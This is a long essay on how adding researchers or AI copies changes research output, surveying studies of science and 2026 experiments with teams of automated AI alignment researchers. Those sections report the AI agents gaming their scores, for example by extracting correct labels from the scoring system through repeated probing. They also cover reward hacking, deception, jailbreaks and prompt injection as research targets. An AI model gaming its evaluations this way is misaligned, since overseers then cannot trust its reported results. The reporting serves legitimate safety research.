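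In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Fabian Waldinger tested for such effects inside departments, using records of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who lost colleagues became neither more nor less productive than those who did not. Taken alone, this suggests that output falls in proportion to the number of people, but the test could easily miss crowding within a field, because two chemists in the same building may work on unrelated problems and have their competitors in other cities. According to another version of the paper, professors depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors but not on their local department, while doctoral students depended heavily on local faculty.

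The departments themselves did suffer. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists caused a lasting drop in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing the same share of its physical capital caused a temporary drop of 0.05. Moser and colleagues, citing related work by Waldinger, attribute the lasting decline to weaker appointments afterward. A laboratory that shuts down some copies of an AI researcher would not have this problem, because it can restore them exactly.

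These figures can't be converted into a value of λ, because standard deviations measure how unusual a loss was among departments, not what fraction of the work disappeared. They do suggest that people mattered more than buildings in the 1930s. That may not be true today, according to a summary of the work published by the London School of Economics (LSE), because science now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. Alignment experiments on large models also need expensive equipment, so a shortage of chips would probably set research back more than a bombed laboratory did.

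### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, 2019) studied what happens to a field when it loses its most prominent member. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used a National Library of Medicine text-matching program to find the papers closest in content to each paper these scientists had led in their last five years of life. Each set of papers served as a small subfield, averaging about 76 papers by the year of the death. They compared these subfields with over 31,000 others built the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

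After a star died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield, and everyone else published more. In the working-paper version, non-collaborators' output rose by an average of 8.6 percent. Non-collaborators had written about 89 percent of the papers before the death, so collaborators' output would have had to fall by roughly 70 percent to cancel the gain. Azoulay and colleagues found that, excluding the star's own papers, the subfields grew overall relative to the comparison group.

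Most of the growth came from people who had worked in other fields. They drew on different literature, and their papers were more likely than usual to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, especially a very accomplished one. Stars had apparently not kept them out by controlling grants or journals, but fewer outsiders came in where a star's close collaborators still influenced funding or publication.

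This has little to do with headcount. A subfield can become more active after losing one person, because that person's standing had shaped what others were willing to try. Thousands of copies of one model could shape a field this way much more strongly. They might write and review most of its papers, all favoring the same approaches. A human researcher, or a different model, with an unfashionable idea would then face something like a star scientist with thousands of loyal collaborators. Large fields can lose diversity even without a dominant figure.

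Replacing a dominant AI model might not open a field to new ideas the way a star scientist's death can. Developers replace models every few months, but a successor that learns from its predecessor's papers may reproduce its conclusions. A laboratory could instead set aside part of its computing power for other models, or start some copies without access to the earlier conclusions. This would matter most in conceptual alignment research, where no experiment forces researchers to change the dominant view. The comparison with AI models is only suggestive, because Azoulay and colleagues studied people whose reputations had taken decades to build, and they caution against applying their findings to fields organized differently from the life sciences.

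### What researchers believe more money and time would bring

Money can expand research without adding researchers. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of professors at about 150 American universities and other institutions to estimate how productive researchers think they are. The professors stated how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Someone who expects to do a lot with an extra dollar or hour should be willing to pay more for it. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 for one less hour of administrative work.

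From these answers, Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field produces about 52 times as much as one at the 10th percentile, given the same money and time. The ratio is about 29 when they compare researchers within narrower fields and adjust for other differences. They consider both figures plausible upper limits, because people may misjudge themselves or answer hypothetical questions carelessly.

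They also calculate that a better division of the existing resources could raise total scientific output by about 160 percent. With the present division, it would take about 40 percent more funding to get the same increase. Output would then grow much faster than funding, but the calculation doesn't test for diminishing returns. It assumes that each researcher has constant returns, so that doubling one person's money and research time doubles that person's output. In the model, researchers also change how they divide their time between seeking grants, research and leisure when funding changes. None of this measures λ, because a professor's answer reflects what the professor expects to produce and probably doesn't account for whether a rival would have found the same thing a month later.

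The survey does bear on how many researcher-equivalents a copy is worth. If human researchers differ by a factor of 29 or more, copying a system that matches one of the best is worth far more than copying one that matches the median. A laboratory could also redirect copies more easily than human scientists. Bertolotti and colleagues point out that researchers face large adjustment costs, citing among other evidence Myers's earlier study of how much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic. A copy can change topic as soon as someone reassigns it. The laboratory would still have to pay for any new experiments, but the copy wouldn't be giving up years of expertise and reputation.

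### From 12 percent to a thousandfold

None of these events came close to doubling a whole field's workforce. The Soviet émigrés added about 12 percent to the output of the fields they affected most, German-speaking academic chemistry lost 17 percent of its professors and lecturers, and each star's subfield lost one person. A thousandfold increase is equivalent to about 61 successive increases of 12 percent.

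Extrapolating to a thousandfold increase in researchers greatly magnifies small errors in λ. If the range of −0.1 to 1.4 from the Soviet influx applied to the whole increase, the effect could be anything from halving the pace of research to multiplying it by about 20,000. That range for λ includes both the average of 0.2 in Sequeira and Neves's meta-regression and full proportionality (λ = 1).

Amdahl's law is another reason to expect λ to fall as the workforce grows, and some fields reach a limit sooner than others. American mathematics reached its limit on posts after an influx of about 1 percent, while American chemistry had room for a third more entrants in the affected classes. Neither migration shows where the limit lies for AI copies in alignment research.

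## Publication studies of team size and field size

The natural experiments involved changes of a few percent in the number of researchers. Publication databases cover a much wider range, from papers by one author to papers by fifty, and from fields that publish a thousand papers a year to fields that publish a hundred thousand. But nobody randomly assigned these authors to teams or fields, and the studies measure the value of research mainly by which papers cite it.

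### The burden of knowledge

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) and others showed that the average research team has grown across fields and that larger teams tend to receive more citations, as Huang and Xie (2026) recount in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*.

One of the three, the economist Benjamin Jones, proposed an explanation for the growth of teams in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). He argues that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Researchers can study for longer or specialize more narrowly, and narrow specialists need to work in teams. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, probably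 the only person in the world who knew how.

American patents fit this account. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and inventors working alone became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Jones also measured the depth of knowledge behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams.

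In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as running out of easy ideas, because each researcher achieves less as the stock of knowledge grows. This raises the depletion exponent β in the idea production function, while crowding has a separate exponent, λ. An AI system that escaped the burden would therefore reach a given goal sooner with any number of copies, but multiplying the copies by 1,000 would still speed up the work by the same factor, 1,000^λ.

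AI copies avoid much of the burden of knowledge because every copy starts with what the model learned in training. But alignment is a young field, so its own literature is probably shallow by Jones's measure, which makes this advantage smaller than it would be in drug development.

The burden could also return in another form. If a thousand copies each wrote up 10,000 words of results a day, they would produce 10 million words a day that were not in their training data. A copy that can hold a million words in its working context could read only a tenth of one day's output. Copies would then have to specialize and work in teams, as people do, although a copy can change its specialty by loading a different set of documents.

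### Small teams and disruptive papers

In a widely cited paper published in *Nature* in 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They asked whether each work turned attention away from earlier work or built on it, using a measure called the disruption index:

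D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the new work and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the new work.

Suppose a new paper on detecting deception in AI systems cites five older papers. Later, six papers cite only the new one, two cite it together with an older one, and four cite only the older ones. D, which ranges from −1 to 1, is then (6 − 2)/12, or 0.33, which makes the paper mildly disruptive. If two papers had cited only the new one and six had cited it together with an older one, D would be −0.33, and the paper would count as developing existing ideas.

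In the preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software as team size rose from one to fifty. Solo authors and teams of five were equally likely to write a paper among the most cited 5 percent, but the solo authors' papers were 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work.

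These are correlations, and they partly reflect the kind of work involved, since a massive experiment needs many people while one person can write a theoretical paper. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers that the same author wrote in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for the content of titles and abstracts. Nearly two thirds of the correlation remained. The remaining correlation still doesn't measure the effect of adding people to a given project, because an author may keep a speculative idea for a small team and recruit more colleagues for an idea that already looks promising.

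Huang and Xie argue that the pattern is largely an artifact of the length of reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper citing it will also cite one of them, which lowers D. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, D rose with team size. They also devised an index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores. In 47 million papers, the average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also separates prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones much better than D does.

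Lin, Yang and Wu reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026) with a Nobel Prize-winning paper as a counterexample. In 1995, soon after physicists first produced a Bose–Einstein condensate (an exotic state of very cold matter) from rubidium, another group reported a much larger one made from sodium. Their paper extended the earlier discovery, which fits its D of −0.55, but the new index gives it +0.61. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to little-cited references. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 100, at most 100 later papers can cite both, so the paper's score against that reference can't fall below 0.8. Famous papers therefore score highly against most of their references, regardless of what they contributed.

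This weakens the main evidence for the new index, since any measure that favors famous papers will give prizewinners high scores. But the reply only partly supports the original finding. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are more likely than solo authors to write papers with very low values of D, but teams could also write more of the highly disruptive papers. The two groups also disagree about whether D falls as reference lists get longer. Given these disputes, a laboratory shouldn't choose the size of its AI teams based on either result.

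### What counts as a team of copies

In these studies, a team is everyone listed as an author on a paper. A thousand copies of one model could count as one author, a team of a thousand, or a thousand people working alone. Which of these comparisons is best depends on why team size matters among people.

If small teams produce newer ideas because they work independently, a laboratory could run its copies in separate groups. James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, recommended something similar for human science in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, suggesting funding for "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". But separate groups can duplicate each other's work. In the earlier example of 200 promising ideas, a hundred researchers who didn't know one another's choices picked only 79 different ones.

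Splitting copies into small groups might also achieve little if they all follow the same plan. Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers that acknowledged funding from major government agencies between 2008 and 2012. They suggest that reviewers may have chosen safe proposals, or that the teams felt bound by what they had proposed. A thousand copies following one laboratory's instructions would be similarly constrained, however small their groups.

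Huang and Xie argue that large teams do better. If they are right, one possible reason is that members of a large team know different things. Copies of one model would gain little from this, so a team of models from several developers would more closely resemble a large human team.

### Attention in very large fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) studied whole fields instead of teams, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As fields publish more papers a year, citations concentrate on papers that are already highly cited. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, while the share of the least cited half fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent. The ranking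 of top papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's is about 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, readers and reviewers with too much to read judge new papers by how they relate to well-known ones, so authors tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas compete with one another, so a promising paper may never build an audience if too many others appear alongside it. A sandpile behaves similarly. When grains fall slowly, a single one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

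A smaller share of papers in larger fields is also highly disruptive (in the top 5 percent on the disruption index). The number of highly disruptive papers, calculated by multiplying this share by the field's total papers, gives a different impression.

| Papers published per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 percent | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 percent | 360 |
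| 100,000 | 0.6 percent | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of papers measured the number of researchers, and the number of highly disruptive papers measured progress, λ would be about 0.42 over the whole range, falling from 0.61 for the first tenfold increase to 0.22 for the second. Larger fields therefore still produce more highly disruptive papers in total, but many fewer for each additional paper.

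The calculation is rough. Large fields are often old, and while Chu and Evans find an effect of size beyond the effect of time, they can't rule out other causes. The table's range of field sizes is also too narrow for the thousandfold case. If each of today's 600 technical safety researchers wrote two papers a year, the field would produce 1,200. A thousand times as many papers would be 1.2 million, 12 times the largest number in the table.

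The first mechanism depends partly on human careers. AI copies don't need to please reviewers or win tenure, so they have less reason to cite a famous paper just to make a good impression. But they would still have to choose what to read, because they would write faster as well as read faster. Suppose a thousand copies each write one report a day and read 20. If they choose at random, each report gets 20 readers on average. If they all use a search tool that ranks reports by how often other copies have used them, they may all read the same 20 and leave the other 980 unread. Copies of one model might make similar choices even without such a tool, since they share the same judgment.

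A laboratory could prevent this more easily than a scientific field could. It can assign reading at random, or order some copies to develop a new idea before the rest judge it. Neither helps with the second mechanism if the copies produce promising ideas faster than the people in charge can decide which to adopt.

### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the disruption index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They concluded that both had become far less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. The Economist reported in August 2026 that this claim had reached Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

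Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blame the decline on missing references. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing them, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. A fault in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with that score from one of the original charts, though the averages still included them. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 papers with the maximum score and no recorded references, and found that 93 had references. Such errors were more common among older papers, which made past research look more disruptive. With maximum scores excluded, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

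*Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a more cautious title, in which such errors "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, told the group's university that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline but does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking (VUB, 2026).

The original researchers, Park, Leahey and Funk, had already prepared a rebuttal, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They reran the analysis on the critics' data without papers that listed no references, and average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also applied the critics' statistical model to their own data and found a decline nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They add that about a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research. It included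 millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series, which would not be expected to cite earlier research.

The rebuttal makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to missing references, but other distortions may remain. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) that the index falls as the volume of research grows. That would also affect the shares of disruptive papers in Chu and Evans's large fields, and would make the λ of 0.42 too low. It would not affect Chu and Evans's results on the concentration of citations, which don't use the index.

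Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence of what extra researchers add, because it describes the average paper and not the total number of disruptive papers. If the share of disruptive papers halves while the number of papers grows tenfold, there are still five times as many disruptive papers. The historical data also don't separate crowding from depletion, and neither do the long-run productivity records. The decline may not extend to alignment either, because Park and colleagues cite several studies in which young or fast-changing fields, including AI, became more disruptive.

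### More papers on fewer topics

The studies so far concern people working with other people. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines what happens when scientists use AI. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts, and human experts checked a sample of its classifications.

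Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.4 years earlier. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, so it may not arise simply because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. Teams on AI papers were 19 percent smaller, mostly because they included fewer junior scientists.

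To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The region covered by a batch of AI papers was 4.6 percent smaller in diameter than the region covered by a batch of other papers. A small difference in diameter can mean a large difference in volume. If topics varied independently in ten directions and the region were 4.6 percent narrower in each, its volume would be 38 percent smaller. Nobody knows how many directions matter, so the figure is more reliable as evidence that AI papers cover a narrower range than as a measure of how much narrower it is.

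Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe many scientists gathering around a popular result without building on one another's work, which leads to more overlap. They think the narrowing happens mainly because AI methods work best on topics with plenty of data.

In the preprint, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The comparison also doesn't show that science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics than it would have without AI, since AI papers make up less than 1 percent of the total and other scientists may still be studying the neglected topics. Most of the evidence predates capable language models, so it concerns AI as a tool for analyzing data rather than AI systems that choose and run their own experiments.

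Other AI tools have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins with a known structure. AlphaFold supplied the missing information, so scientists could move into neglected areas. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel, though the benefit depends on how researchers use it.

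In alignment, AI copies could be drawn to problems with a clear score, as scientists in Hao and colleagues' study were drawn to problems with plentiful data. If a laboratory judged its copies by the number of successful results, output could triple while conceptual questions, which have no score, received no more attention than before. Copies that built good tests for problems without them would help alignment in roughly the way AlphaFold helped research on neglected proteins.

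### Citations and deadlines

Citation measures are too slow to guide a short capability cap. Researchers often calculate the disruption index from the citations a paper receives in its first five years, so a one-year cap would end long before anyone could tell which of its papers were disruptive. Some valuable work takes even longer to be noticed. Wu and colleagues scored papers by how late their main burst of citations came, and the average score for teams of one or two was four times that for teams of ten. A field with no deadline can wait for such work, but a solution that everyone overlooks for ten years would be of no use under a short cap.

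Citations also show what researchers use, whether or not it is right. If a thousand copies adopted a new test for deception and stopped citing older tests, the paper that introduced it would be highly cited and rated highly disruptive, even if a misaligned model could easily pass the test. In most sciences, someone would eventually notice the mistake and the citations would shift. But if developers relied on the test to decide when to end a cap, the correction could come too late.

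A laboratory running AI copies could still use the same kinds of measures to check for crowding. It would have complete records of what every copy read and reused, so it could count each day how many reports no copy had read and track how often the most used results changed. If the same 50 results remained the most used for months, the laboratory would have good reason to assign some copies to other research directions. It would still need experiments to test whether those results were correct.

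## Experiments with teams of AI alignment researchers

In two 2026 studies, researchers working with Anthropic had small teams of AI copies work on alignment problems. Unlike the evidence from human science, these studies tested AI copies directly. But the main teams had only five to twelve members, and every problem had a score.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In their April study, Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. Ideally, the strong model draws on what it already knows and ignores its teacher's errors. The share of the performance gap that a method closes is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

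PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent, a training method that gets the strong model to 65 percent has a PGR of 0.25.

The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two members of the research team spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine AARs, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked for five days in separate computing environments, sharing findings on a forum and borrowing one another's code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 in 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for model use and computing.

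These figures don't show how many human researchers an AAR is worth. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the AARs' total. They also tuned other people's published methods, while the AARs could invent new ones. Because the AARs could submit answers for scoring without limit, the data meant to test their methods also guided their search.

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports how two of the best methods performed on other tasks. The top method scored 0.94 at judging math answers and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still double the human-tuned result. The other method scored 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse on code.

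Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the AARs' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they drew out Sonnet's judgments too crudely, and they tested only one idea, so the result is only weak evidence that such methods can't work at full scale. Still, a laboratory needs methods that work on its own models, and on this evidence the AARs did not find one, despite their speed on small models.

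The AARs also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, AARs ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

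This problem could grow with the number of copies. If each AAR had a 1 percent chance of finding a trick that nobody notices, a team of nine would find one about 9 percent of the time and a team of a thousand almost always. Because the highest score wins, one such trick could decide the result. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) finds that current research agents are not yet good enough at locating such cheats.

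### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten problems rather than one, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each problem, a team of five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix it in a small open model. Each AAR read a shared survey of the literature, wrote up a method, got its code approved by a monitoring model, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

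The score combines three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues calculated how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved therefore scores zero. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They also helped on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

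Combining benchmarks was essential. In a separate experiment, three teams of eight AARs each tried to prevent jailbreaks using a single benchmark. Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained 453 of them. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but on the tests the team hadn't seen, its best method did about as well as no training. Adding more AARs to a team would probably have produced more methods that worked only on its benchmark.

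The fixes may also have reduced some general abilities. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A later version of the paper, retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

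For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The AARs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and a team of AARs took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest. The human researchers submitted written proposals and couldn't revise them after seeing a result, whereas the AARs learned from every score. The AARs' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the top score among so many is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was.

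Anthropic's summary of the August study makes the AARs' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that on deception the AARs closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. But the first figure is for the AARs' best methods, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average of all six human ideas. The AARs' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human one.

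Chen and colleagues also gave each of 30 teams a human researcher's idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. All the teams had read the same human literature before they started, and people had already chosen the benchmarks, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal part in coming up with ideas. People may still have to supply a good score for AARs to improve, though AARs may need little guidance after that.

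### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In both studies, most of the work involved fixing models much weaker than the AARs. Chen and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data, not new training methods. They measured progress with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and another grades the response.

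In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect audit score, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can replace most of Anthropic's alignment training.

It does suggest that AARs could work on models near the frontier under a capability cap. But experiments on these models can be slow. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues expect progress on these failures to slow down because each test takes so long, and extra copies of the AARs would not remove that delay.

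### Whether copies spread out

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine AARs to test whether different starting points keep copies from converging on the same few ideas. In the directed team, each AAR began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that read a model's internal workings. The undirected team got no suggestions.

To measure idea diversity, Claude sorted each proposal into one of eleven families of method. Wen and colleagues then calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

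H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of proposals in family i. Entropy is 0 bits if all proposals belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. The undirected team's entropy soon fell sharply as its members settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The team finished with a PGR a little under 0.7, almost three times the human result but well below the directed team's 0.97.

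More detailed guidance didn't work as well. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of them were again variations on self-training, and the AARs wasted computing power on ideas that seemed good but didn't work in practice. AARs with a fixed workflow also did worse than those that could plan their own experiments.

Chen and colleagues then got a different result when they tested human ideas on jailbreaks with 21 teams of five AARs. Seven teams had no human idea, seven shared one, and seven had a different idea for each AAR. Giving each AAR a different idea raised initial diversity to 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for a shared idea, which is roughly the difference between four equally popular families of methods and three. The advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, with nearly every AAR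 using the same kind of method. The teams without human ideas finished with slightly higher scores, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

The August result is better replicated, since Wen and colleagues had only one team of each kind. But the starting points also differed. Chen and colleagues told their AARs to switch if another approach clearly won, and a shared leaderboard showed them which approach was winning. A vague direction may keep an AAR exploring longer than a specific idea that it can test and abandon within hours. Giving thousands of copies different ideas on the first day would therefore probably not be enough, and a laboratory might also have to keep some of them from seeing the leaderboard.

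Low diversity isn't always a sign of wasted work, because a good team should concentrate on one approach if it is the best. On two of the ten failures, the AARs switched to a different family of approaches partway through, when it began to score better. Across the ten failures, teams that explored more widely did not score higher.

Another experiment suggests that the AARs may still have missed better methods. Chen and colleagues let a judge reject any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The best score rose from 23 to 34 percent on sycophancy and stayed at 41 percent on power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

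Sharing results should reduce duplication, but there is only weak evidence that it helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy, the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and they warn that repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this drop. Removing internet access while keeping the literature survey raised the score to 29.4 percent, so unless web search does harm, luck alone can apparently change the result by six points.

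*AReaL-RSI* (2026), a newer study outside alignment, found that sharing works best when agents also have different roles. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles wrote code for graphics chips that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than code from independent agents, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time than code from agents that only shared. These ranges imply that in at least one case, agents that shared without roles wrote slower code than agents that didn't share at all.

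### How quickly returns fell

Across the ten August runs, the teams reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run. If the score rose as a power of the number of methods tried, this would imply an exponent of log(1/0.8)/log 4, or about 0.16.

Two longer runs show the same slowdown in more detail. Twelve AARs, each with eight chips, spent seven days trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same for a model with 72 billion. The score depends on how many failures improved and by how much. A score of 20 could mean that a method closed about a fifth of the gap on each of the ten failures.

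| Time since the start | Best score, 32B model | Best score, 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.19 | 4.18 |
| 1 day | 17.13 | 20.19 |
| 3 days | 18.25 | 38.66 |
| 7 days | 21.61 | 38.66 |

The 32B team made more than half of its total progress in the first two hours, or 24 agent-hours. The rest took almost 2,000 agent-hours. The 72B team started more slowly and then did better, but none of its 112 attempts in the last 80 hours beat its earlier best method.

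Besides a shortage of ideas, progress slowed because Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. They did this because the easiest way to make a model look safe is to have it refuse more requests. One of the 32B team's methods scored 48.02, more than twice the winning score, but it failed this check, as did almost all the other rejected methods. More AARs would help only if they found methods that improve safety without making the model less useful, and the scores don't show how many such methods remain.

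Higher scores also may not mean much safer behavior. For deception and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), Chen and colleagues ranked every method that improved the score without failing the capability check. They then audited four methods for each problem with Petri, whose ratings run from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method's rank by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
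|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method in the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all of the improvement that the best one did. If the methods had been independent attempts, a small team could have gotten most of the benefit, because three picked at random would include at least one from the upper half about 88 percent of the time. But the AARs built on earlier results, so a method of median quality might have been hard to find on the first day.

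Chen and colleagues present the pattern "as a question rather than a result", because four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow improvement. In the full report, they offer three explanations. The benchmarks may stop predicting behavior well once a method scores fairly well on them. The small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Or each doubling of the benchmark score may bring the same improvement in the audit, which would look like a plateau on a linear scale. Only the last explanation would give a laboratory much reason to keep adding copies to the same search.

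### Why these figures are not λ

The elasticity of the 32B score to cumulative effort is the percentage by which the score rises when total agent-hours rise by 1 percent. Between two hours and one day, agent-hours rose 12-fold, so the elasticity is

log(17.13/11.19) / log 12 = 0.17

From the end of the first day to the end of the week, agent-hours rose sevenfold and the elasticity was 0.12. For the 72B model, the elasticity fell from 0.63 over the first day to zero over the last 80 hours.

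Effort rose only because the same twelve AARs kept working, so 0.12 is not an estimate of the parallel-labor exponent λ, which describes what happens when more AARs work at once. It therefore doesn't imply that a thousandfold workforce would speed up research only 2.3-fold.

With a constant workforce, effective effort in Jones's formula grows in proportion to time, whatever the value of λ. The slowdown in the score therefore reflects depletion, and perhaps also a limit that the score is approaching. If the score measured the stock of ideas A, and A had risen far above its starting level, the elasticity would equal 1/β, so an elasticity of 0.12 would mean a β of about 8. Like any estimate of β, that number depends on the choice of scale.

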